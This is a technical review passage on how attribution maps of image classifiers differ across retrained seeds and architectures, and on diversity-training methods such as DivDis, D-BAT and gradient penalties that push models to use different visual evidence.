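In their main comparison, Watson and colleagues report 33% consistency for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The 33% is the SHAP result for DenseNet-121 on X-rays, while the 94% comes from a support-vector machine on digits. The gap is larger on digits alone, where no single network scored above 7%. The support-vector machine's high score is expected because its training problem has essentially one best solution, so retraining returns nearly the same model.

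Consistency can be low even when the maps are nearly the same. Suppose one copy gives a certain pixel 1.00% of the credit in every picture and the other gives it 1.01%. A linear classifier can separate the copies perfectly using that pixel, so their consistency is 0 even if the maps look identical to a person. The measure can also miss large differences, because the classifier receives only one map at a time. Suppose one copy highlights the left half of odd-numbered pictures and the right half of even-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. The two collections of maps look alike, so the classifier can do no better than chance and consistency is close to 1, although the copies highlight opposite halves of every picture.

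The locations of the differences are more informative. On the digits, Watson and colleagues found them mainly around the strokes that distinguish one number from another. On the X-rays, some differences fell on the lungs and heart and others on the background, which suggests that some copies may have picked up irrelevant cues. Watson and colleagues also found that digit networks trained with different seeds had similar final layers but dissimilar convolutional layers, which may explain how the copies reach the same answers from different features.

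### Which source of randomness matters most

A new seed usually changes several things at once, so Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, data order and dropout separately in pools of 100 networks. For images, they trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Whichever source of randomness they varied, average accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 92.7% and 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

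They compared maps from pairs of models that gave the same picture the same label, using the share of top-ranked features that both maps contain:

overlap = (number of features in the top k of both maps) / k

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so its top 10% contains 307 of them. If two maps shared 200 of these, their overlap would be 0.65. Two random maps would overlap by 0.10 on average, so the result must always be judged against the chosen percentage. Apicella and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, and with four attribution methods: input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer.

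Varying the starting weights generally produced lower overlap than varying the data order or dropout. The pattern was clear for fully connected networks trained on tables of numbers and weaker for ResNet-20 on images. Apicella and colleagues changed the type of data and the type of network together, so they could not determine which caused this difference.

Among the image networks, raising the Rashomon set's accuracy tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points let many more ResNet-20 models qualify as near-optimal, but the overlap between their maps hardly changed. Loosening the accuracy requirement is therefore not a reliable way to find models that use different evidence.

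These results also suggest a problem with retraining pre-trained networks, because copies fine-tuned from the same download share most of their starting weights. A new seed changes only the new final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Watson and colleagues fine-tuned their DenseNets this way, which may partly explain why the DenseNets were more consistent than the digit networks.

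Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, varied only the starting weights, using tables and news text instead of images. They trained 100 networks on each of three tables and 20 on the text, then kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The networks they kept gave almost indistinguishable outputs, but the distances between their attribution maps varied widely. Comparing all the attribution values often gave very different results from comparing only the top-ranked features, and which comparison showed the larger difference depended on the dataset and attribution method.

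Müller and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to retraining. Some methods, including a common version of SHAP, use random sampling, so they can produce different maps for the same model and input. Some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others before their maps stabilized. Standard Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it involves no sampling.

### Fine detail and region

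Retrained digit networks had low consistency, whereas 32 networks trained with different seeds all relied on the same block in the four-block composite images of Teney and colleagues. These results need not conflict, because they measure different things. Attribution maps can differ reliably in their fine detail while highlighting the same region.

For example, take a composite of a digit and a photograph, with each half divided into two cells. Three models distribute their credit in the same way for every picture:

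| | Digit, left | Digit, right | Photograph, left | Photograph, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Model Q | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Model R | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

P and Q have different strongest cells, so their top-1 overlap is 0. A linear classifier can always tell their maps apart, so their consistency is 0. P and R also score 0 on both measures, although P uses only the digit and R uses only the photograph. Adding up the credit in each half distinguishes the two pairs, because the digit gets 100% in P's and Q's maps and 0% in R's.

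The digit results of Watson and colleagues fit this explanation, since the differences lay mostly on the digit itself. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) supports it more directly. It notes that attribution maps can vary between seeds, but reports that correlations between models' region-level scores stayed stable when ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, another convolutional network, were retrained. This stability was in the pattern across regions, so individual maps may still have changed.

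Retraining may still change the region. Simplicity bias may lead a model to the same block of a composite image whatever the seed, but a natural photograph may contain two cues that are about equally easy to learn, and different seeds could then lead the model to different cues. Watson and colleagues may have seen an example of this when the background of X-rays changed, but they did not measure how much of the total credit moved there.

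### Grad-CAM maps of retrained models

Neither Watson and colleagues nor Apicella and colleagues used Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid hides much of the detail they compared. If the maps for P and Q had one cell for the digit and one for the photograph, they would be identical.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) evaluated eight attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. For both pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays. The three networks for each condition performed similarly. Their AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged from 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia and from 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax.

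Arun and colleagues compared maps with a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, and chose 0.5 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. Grad-CAM maps for pneumonia met this threshold both between the two InceptionV3 copies and between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. Maps for pneumothorax fell below it in both comparisons.

The pass for pneumonia is weak evidence of agreement. In the same study, one network's Grad-CAM maps for different, randomly chosen pneumonia X-rays had an average similarity of 0.54, so two smooth maps can exceed 0.5 without showing the same evidence. The failure for pneumothorax is also hard to interpret, because the networks' final grids had only 10 by 10 cells, and Arun and colleagues note that a change in a single cell can alter a large patch of the enlarged map. An earlier study of the same kind, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality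 localization in medical imaging* (2020), found that Grad-CAM maps were more similar across architectures than those of the other methods it compared, which may partly reflect their smoothness.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pre-trained networks to predict how authentic people found AI-generated pictures. The output was a rating instead of a class, so they computed Grad-CAM from the gradient of the rating. They kept each network's convolutional layers fixed and trained ten new heads on top of them, varying the seed and the split of the 1,367 pictures into training and test sets.

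| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation between the ten heads' predictions | Correlation between their Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Barlow Twins is a ResNet that learned its features from unlabelled pictures. Similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. The DenseNet heads agreed more closely in their predictions than the VGG heads did, but less closely in their maps. For DenseNet, the top 5% of pixels in two maps had an average intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.41. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 58% of their pixels.

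Grad-CAM maps would probably correlate less strongly than this if the whole network were retrained. The convolutional layers were fixed, so all ten heads received the same feature maps and only the weights on those maps could vary. Re Depaolini and Hasson also departed from the standard procedure by removing channels that worsened the predictions before computing the heat maps.

### Grad-CAM maps across architectures

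The same experiment found much weaker agreement between architectures than between heads on the same network. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each network and compared the averages. The correlations tended to be moderate, but they varied widely between pictures, so a few examples could have suggested either close agreement or almost none. With a form of occlusion instead of Grad-CAM, the correlations between architectures were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

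The VGG maps may have stood out because the VGG networks relied on image quality to predict authenticity. People tended to rate high-quality pictures as more authentic, so a model could predict authenticity by detecting quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). The other four networks retained correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. EfficientNet-B3 predicted the original ratings slightly less well than VGG-16 but retained a correlation of 0.20.

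The VGG heads had some of the most stable maps in the experiment, so stability does not show that a model uses the intended cue. Some of the difference between architectures may also come from Grad-CAM itself. VGG's last convolutional layer has a finer grid than ResNet's, which changes the map even when the models use similar evidence.

### Combining parts or treating them as alternatives

Architectures can also differ in how they combine evidence from several regions, which a single heat map may not show. Suppose two models each add 1 to the "bird" score for a visible head and 1 for a visible tail. The rival class has a fixed score of 0.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Both models label the full picture a bird, with identical Grad-CAM maps for "bird". Covering the head lowers the "bird" score to 1. The first model still labels the picture a bird, because either part alone is enough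 to exceed 0.5, but the second switches to the rival class, because exceeding 1.5 takes both parts.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, tested for such differences in 13 networks of similar size and accuracy. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into a 7 by 7 grid and blurred all but a few of the 49 patches. They counted a set of unblurred patches as sufficient if it kept the probability of the predicted class at 90% or more of its original value and no smaller set within it did. If the original probability was 80%, for example, the set had to keep it at 72% or more. They then searched for as many of these sets as they could find.

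Jiang and colleagues next removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. A high count means the model's confidence falls gradually as parts disappear. They call this behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it can use any of several small sets but loses confidence quickly when part of a set is missing.

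| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | ResNet-50 with newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
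| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Larger sufficient sets contain more possible subsets, which explains some of the high counts for transformers. Size does not explain the count for ConvNeXt-T, which has nine times as many subsets that keep half the probability as ResNet50-C2, although the two models' sufficient sets are about equally small and numerous. The training recipe also matters. ResNet50-C2 has more sufficient sets than the older ResNet-50, and training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network cut its number of subsets that keep half the probability by about 80%.

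Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside a network. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. In a version of ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the last count from 3,090 to 673. In a similarly modified Swin-T, it fell from 4,276 to 943. In both cases, changing this one component altered how the network combined evidence without reducing its accuracy on ImageNet.

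Jiang and colleagues tested whether networks also use different regions by computing a heat map from one network, revealing the highlighted areas of a blurred picture in order of importance, and recording how quickly a second network became confident. Networks of the same type were the most similar. Regions from the heat maps of older convolutional networks quickly made every type of network confident, but regions from ConvNeXt's heat maps worked much less well for the older networks. The older networks may therefore rely on a narrower set of features, many of which the newer ones also use. These results are averages over thousands of pictures, and on many individual pictures all the networks used similar features.

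### The smallest sufficient set of pixels

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) objected to the 90% rule. If a model gives its top class a probability of only 30%, a set of patches passes at 27%, even if another class now scores higher. They instead searched for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's top label when a fixed value replaces all other pixels. Their search isn't limited to a grid of patches, but the set it finds is only approximately minimal, and the model may have little confidence in the preserved label.

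They applied this search to 15 models from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table covers the most accurate model from each family, with accuracy measured on the 500 labeled pictures. The size column gives the average share of the picture that the set covered when the model was correct. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The last column gives the highest overlap with EVA Giant that the average sizes would allow, reached if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one.

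| Model | Accuracy | Size of set | Overlap with EVA Giant | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant (transformer) | 89.4% | 5.2% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge | 89.4% | 6.3% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| ViT Large (transformer) | 90.0% | 9.8% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.2% | 13.6% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 22.4% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

For Inception, the limit is 2 × 5.2 / (5.2 + 22.4) = 0.38. Inception has the lowest overlap with EVA Giant, but much of the gap is due to the size of its sets. As a share of the limit, all four models have a similar overlap with EVA Giant, roughly 30% to 37%. The comparison between EVA Giant and ConvNeXt is the clearest evidence of a difference in location, because the two models have the same accuracy on this sample and sets of similar size.

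A small set doesn't necessarily show that a model normally ignores the rest of the scene. A picture with 95% of its pixels replaced looks nothing like the training data, and the model may just tolerate such pictures. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, but they did not test this. Sets were also larger for incorrect predictions than for correct ones, by about 2.6% of the picture's area after adjusting for differences between models.

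The low overlaps may also exaggerate how much the models disagree. Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked set from each model, whereas Jiang and colleagues found between 6 and 13 sufficient sets per picture on average. Two models could both recognise a bird from either its head or its tail and still have no overlap if the search returned the head for one and the tail for the other.

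## Training models to use different evidence

Retraining a model or changing its architecture leaves it to chance whether the new model uses a different region. Diversity training penalises models for being alike. Some methods compare the models' gradients, which show the parts of the input each model is sensitive to, and need only the training pictures. Others compare predictions on extra, unlabelled pictures, some of which must not follow the pattern in the training data. The experiments below date from 2017 to 2024, and many used very small networks.

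### Penalising the inputs an earlier model used

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a method called find-another-explanation. It trains models one after another and penalises each for sensitivity to the inputs that mattered most to its predecessors. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

loss = classification error + λ × Σ (A × g)² + a small penalty on large weights

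Here g is the slope of the model's log probabilities, added up over the classes, with respect to one input value of one picture. A is 1 if that value is off limits and 0 if it is not. The sum runs over every input value of every training picture, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first model with every A set to 0.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and set A to 1 wherever a gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This cutoff typically marked 2% to 5% of the values.
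3. Train the next model with those values off limits.
4. Add the new model's marks to the old ones and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could classify every picture from the corners alone or the top row alone. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. With λ at 1,000, the second model switched to the top row. The third model, penalised for using either rule with λ raised to 1,000,000, did no better than guessing. A penalty that strong can lower accuracy by itself, so Ross and colleagues relied more on the model's gradients, which had become noisy and did not indicate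 a new rule.

A weaker penalty can lead a model to use both rules instead of switching from one to the other. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners by hand and varied the strength of the penalty and the number of marked pictures, the model used both rules over a wide range of settings.

The second image test used MNIST digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × the digit, so a 3 always came with shade 180. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on digits without squares. A single round of find-another-explanation brought accuracy back to normal. The method worked even though the square's position changed, because each picture has its own set of marks. In some cases, the last models began to use the squares again.

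λ cannot be chosen by ordinary validation, because the validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error, and found that a value ten times too high or too low made little difference. Each new model requires a full training run, and each step must also compute and adjust the input gradients.

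A confident model can have gradients close to zero even for inputs it depends on. So it could satisfy the penalty by responding less to small changes in the marked pixels while still using them.

### Penalising gradients that point the same way

Teney and colleagues train the whole collection at once and compare every pair of models. For each training picture, they take the gradient of each model's highest class score with respect to the input and compute the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

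δ = ∇g₁ · ∇g₂

Suppose a picture has only two input values, the first for the digit and the second for the photograph. If two models both use the digit and have gradients [3, 0] and [2, 0], the dot product of their gradients is 6. If one model uses the digit and the other uses the photograph, with gradients [3, 0] and [0, 2], the dot product is 0. The full loss is the sum of the models' classification errors plus λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training pictures.

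Gradients describe how a model's answers change as the picture changes. All the models give nearly the same answers on the training pictures, so their gradients determine how far they diverge on slightly different pictures. Comparing weights instead would not work, because rearranging a network's channels changes its weights without changing its answers.

In the main test, fully connected networks with two hidden layers classified the four-block composites. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only the named block matches the label. Guessing would score 50%. The first row gives the accuracy of networks trained with the other three blocks randomised, which serves as a ceiling.

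| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for this network | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Changing the random seed produced only models that relied on the digit. With the penalty, every run of 32 models included some that used each of the four blocks, though a model was typically good at only one. Models still did worse on the harder blocks. The best vehicle model scored 11.1 points above chance out of a possible 18.7, while the best house-number model scored 31.8 out of a possible 39.7. Four other regularization methods, including dropout, never raised accuracy above 55% on any block except the digit.

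Teney and colleagues first trained the models in sequence, as Ross and colleagues had done, but could not match the results of training them together. Each new model differed only slightly from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit. The corner rule in the 5 by 5 pictures depends on only four pixels, so one round of marks can cover it, but a network can recognize a digit from many different sets of pixels.

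The method takes little computation when the classifiers are small. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop and could train 96 classifiers at the same time. The only extra computation is the second derivatives needed to adjust the gradients. The method has no rule for when to stop adding models. Using more than 64 seemed to help, but Teney and colleagues warn that too few may leave several cues mixed in one model, and too many may split a useful rule into pieces.

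The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. One test used pictures of six activities whose settings changed between training and testing, such as climbing on rock and climbing on ice. With 64 models, the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. But a penalty that kept each model's gradients small without comparing models reached 67.0%.

In the tests on natural photographs, the classifiers used features from a fixed ResNet, which had already averaged each feature map over the grid, so the penalty could compare channels but not positions. Two models trained this way might use different channels that are active in the same region, and their Grad-CAM maps could look alike.

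### Making predictions independent

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compares predictions instead of gradients. Lee and colleagues put several heads on one shared network and train them all to label the training pictures correctly. They also penalise the heads for making related predictions on unlabelled target pictures, in which the cues do not always occur together.

The obvious approach would be to reward the heads for disagreeing. Lee and colleagues point out that this can fail, because a model and its exact opposite disagree about every picture while using the same features. They therefore penalise mutual information, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's:

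MI = Σ p(a, b) × log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of labels. Here p(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b, p(a) is how often the first head predicts a overall, and p(b) is how often the second predicts b overall. If the heads are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), and the result is 0.

For example, suppose the unlabelled pictures pair a zero or a one with a car or a truck, with all four combinations equally common. The first head uses only the digit. The table compares four possible second heads, using natural logarithms.

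| Second head | Same label as the digit head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the digit head | 100% | 0.69 |
| Exact opposite of the digit head | 0% | 0.69 |
| Photograph head | 50% | 0 |
| Head that always answers A | 50% | 0 |

Mutual information rejects both the copy and the opposite. It can't reject a head that gives every unlabelled picture the same label, because a constant answer reveals nothing about anything. DivDis therefore has a second penalty, which compares the mix of labels each head gives with an expected mix, usually the one in the training data. If half of the labels should be A, this penalty is 0.69 for the constant head and 0 for the others. The full loss is

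loss = classification errors of all heads + λ₁ × mutual information of all pairs + λ₂ × label-mix penalties

Each training step processes one batch of labelled pictures and one of unlabelled pictures, so it takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step. On a simple two-dimensional task, both heads first learned the same rule and learned different rules only later, as the mutual information fell. Stopping training as soon as the classification error levels off could therefore produce two nearly identical heads. It is safer to wait until the mutual information has levelled off too.

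Lee and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water and land. They removed every training picture in which the bird did not match the background, so the bird and the background each predicted the label perfectly. They then measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest, known as worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy can hide poor performance in one group, as it did for an ordinary network that averaged 60.5% but got only 7.0% right in its worst group.

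| Method, with two heads or models | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble, keeping the better model | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

DivDis used 16 labelled target pictures to choose between its heads. Giving the plain ensemble the same pictures raised its score by only 1.2 points, so nearly all the gain came from training the heads to differ. The comparison is less fair to the gradient penalty, which normally uses many more than the two models it had here. DivDis also had unlabelled pictures of birds on the "wrong" backgrounds, which neither a plain ensemble nor the gradient penalty uses.

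The gain was much smaller on a shortcut that occurs naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax show a drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network can learn to detect the drain. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and left it almost unchanged for those with one (0.904 before and 0.902 after).

### Training a second model to disagree

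D-BAT (diversity by disagreement training) keeps the simpler idea of rewarding disagreement, but applies it in sequence. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, train a first model in the ordinary way and leave it fixed. (Their paper shares its main title with the one by Watson and colleagues but is a separate work.) They train the second model to label the training pictures correctly while contradicting the first on unlabelled ones. For two classes, the loss is

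loss = classification error + α × agreement

agreement = −log( p₁(A) × p₂(B) + p₁(B) × p₂(A) )

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first model gives to class A, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both give A a probability of 90%, that chance is 0.18 and the agreement is 1.71. If the second model lowers its probability for A to 10%, the chance rises to 0.82 and the agreement falls to 0.20. If the first model is undecided, at 50%, the agreement is 0.69 whatever the second model answers, so the picture has no effect on its training. With more than two classes, the method treats the label predicted by one of the models as A and combines all the others into B.

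Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together but found it unstable. It tended to produce two complicated models and lose the simplest one, which may be the right one. Teney and colleagues found the opposite with gradients, possibly because a second model can satisfy a gradient penalty by moving to a neighbouring pixel, whereas D-BAT requires it to change its predictions.

The results depend on which unlabelled pictures were used. The table gives accuracy on test pictures in which the simpler cue is random. The unlabelled pictures were of the same kind as the test pictures in the "matched" column but not in the "unmatched" column. For example, the unmatched digits came with photographs of frogs or cats instead of cars and trucks.

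| Training pictures | Ordinary model | D-BAT, matched | D-BAT, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and item of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

In another test, each digit had its own colour during training, and D-BAT raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. The second model had learned to use shape, but Grad-CAM could easily miss this difference because colour and shape cover the same pixels.

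On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, accuracy at a new hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in several visual styles, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. These results tell us less about spatial evidence than those on composites, because better accuracy in a new setting does not show which region the second model uses.

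D-BAT can also fail by creating a new shortcut. If the network can easily tell unlabelled pictures from training pictures, it can keep using the old cue on the training pictures and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Large networks do this more easily, so they need a smaller α. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. For the larger datasets, searching for settings and training took about two weeks on one graphics processor.

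### How the unlabelled pictures affect the result

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT independently in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They described each set of unlabelled pictures by its spurious ratio, the share of pictures for which the shortcut gives the correct label. The ratio is 1 when the shortcut is always right, 0.5 when it is no better than guessing between two classes, and 0 when it is always wrong.

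In the example with zeros, ones, cars and trucks, the first model uses the digit but the true label depends on the photograph, so the aim is to find a model that uses the photograph.

| Unlabelled pictures | Spurious ratio | Photograph model agrees with digit model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Only zero with truck and one with car | 0 | 0% | 0.69 |

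When the unlabelled pictures are a balanced mix, the photograph model has the lowest possible mutual information with the digit model, which is what DivDis rewards. D-BAT most rewards a model that disagrees with the digit model about every picture, and the photograph model disagrees about only some. When the unlabelled pictures are all exceptions, the photograph model disagrees about every one, so D-BAT rewards it. Its mutual information with the digit model is then at its maximum, so DivDis penalises it.

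Benoit and colleagues proved this pattern for a simple two-dimensional task and confirmed it on composites of digits and photographs. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from the value that suited each method best. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or adding models did not recover the lost accuracy. As the ratio approached 1, both methods did no better than guessing, because the unlabelled pictures no longer distinguished the two cues. The unlabelled Waterbirds pictures that Lee and colleagues used were close to balanced, so their figure of 82.4% comes from conditions that suit DivDis.

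Results also depend on the network's architecture and pre-training. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points, and the best combination differed between the two datasets. With the second-best network on fully confounded Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4%. ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted which network would work.

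Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled pictures. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and found two misleading rules, one that a fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both rules fitted all the training pictures. When the unlabelled pictures contradicted the first rule, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When they contradicted the second, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT's second model is useful only if the unlabelled pictures contradict the rule that the first model learned.

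Disagreement alone does not guarantee that any of the models is accurate. Suppose two unlabelled pictures both belong to class A, and three models label them AB, BA and BB. Each pair of models agrees on at most one picture, so the models are diverse, but none gets more than half of the labels right. Benoit and colleagues proved that the same can happen with 2n − 1 models for any number of pictures n. Diversity training works in practice because networks still tend to learn fairly simple rules, and one of those rules may be the right one.

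### Gradient penalties compared with output penalties

Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the four-block composites. The earlier experiments used 16 by 16 pixel versions of these pictures, with 8 by 8 pixels per block. Lee and colleagues also tried 32 by 32 pixels. They note that the gradient results below come from their own implementation, except for the shared-weights row, which has no such note.

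| Method | Picture size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models with shared weights | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
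| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

Doubling the height and width made the gradient penalty fail on every block except the digit, while DivDis gave similar results at both sizes. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger number of inputs. A digit that covered 64 pixels now covers 256, so two models have more ways to use different pixels of the same digit. This would satisfy the penalty even if neither model learned to use another block. The same effect would also explain the trouble Teney and colleagues had with training in sequence.

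DivDis is not a complete solution either. At the larger size, both methods score close to chance on the vehicle. At the smaller size, the gradient penalty does better on the vehicle than DivDis, even though DivDis had extra pictures in which the four blocks varied independently. DivDis did score over 75% on the vehicle in the two-block composites, which had larger colour photographs and only one competing cue. These results suggest that diversity training can miss a difficult cue when several easier ones are available. An accurate model that uses a region may therefore exist even if training fails to find it.

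A gradient penalty can complicate a later comparison of heat maps, because it trains the models to have different gradients and Grad-CAM computes its maps from gradients. In their larger experiments, Teney and colleagues multiplied each gradient by its feature, much as Grad-CAM does, because this worked better with a ResNet. Different maps from such models may partly reflect the training objective instead of a change in what drives the predictions. The penalties in DivDis and D-BAT don't use heat maps or gradients with respect to the picture, so a difference between the maps is more independent evidence that the predictions depend on different things. Lee and colleagues found a difference between the Grad-CAM maps of two DivDis heads.

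### Sampling around a reference model

Another approach starts from one good model and explores its neighbours, without requiring them to differ in any particular way. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, keep the reference model fixed and place an adjustable transformation in front of it. Each setting of the transformation counts as a new model, so there is no need to retrain anything. The procedure has four steps:

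1. Choose a maximum tolerance, and begin with the reference model alone.
2. Pick one input feature and change it in steps.
3. Record each setting whose loss stays within the current tolerance.
4. Raise the tolerance and repeat, until it reaches the maximum.

The result is a sample of the Rashomon set, which an investigator can use to find the lowest and highest importance each feature has in any recorded model. Li and colleagues tested the method on tabular data, such as criminal records and credit applications, with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.15. Across the sampling methods they compared, a higher tolerance generally widened the range of importance, but recording more models did not. One rival method produced more models than theirs but did not consistently cover a wider range.

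They did not test images, and this kind of sampling may work poorly on them. If the reference model uses only the digit, changing the brightness of the photograph's pixels does not affect its answers. Changing pixels one at a time would therefore produce many models that use the digit and none that use the photograph. The sampling can show how much a cue's importance varies among models close to the reference, but it is a poor way to find a model that relies on a region the reference ignores.

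### Choosing a method and the number of models

The choice depends mainly on which pictures are available. If there are unlabelled pictures in which the competing cues indicate different classes, DivDis and D-BAT are the stronger options. Labelling a small random sample of them and checking how often the ordinary model is right gives a rough estimate of the spurious ratio. A ratio around 0.5 favours DivDis, and one close to 0 favours D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties in proportion to such an estimate, or collecting pictures to reach a suitable ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, few of the pictures separate the cues, so neither method is likely to help much.

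Without such pictures, the investigator can still use the gradient methods. If the investigator already suspects a particular region, marking it by hand is more direct than waiting for find-another-explanation to reveal it. In the 5 by 5 pictures, Ross and colleagues could switch the network's rule by marking only 50 training examples, or 0.2% of the data, as long as every batch included marked examples. For a network too large to compare pixel by pixel, the penalty should apply at a layer that still has a grid, before any averaging over positions, because a penalty applied after averaging cannot encourage the models to use different places.

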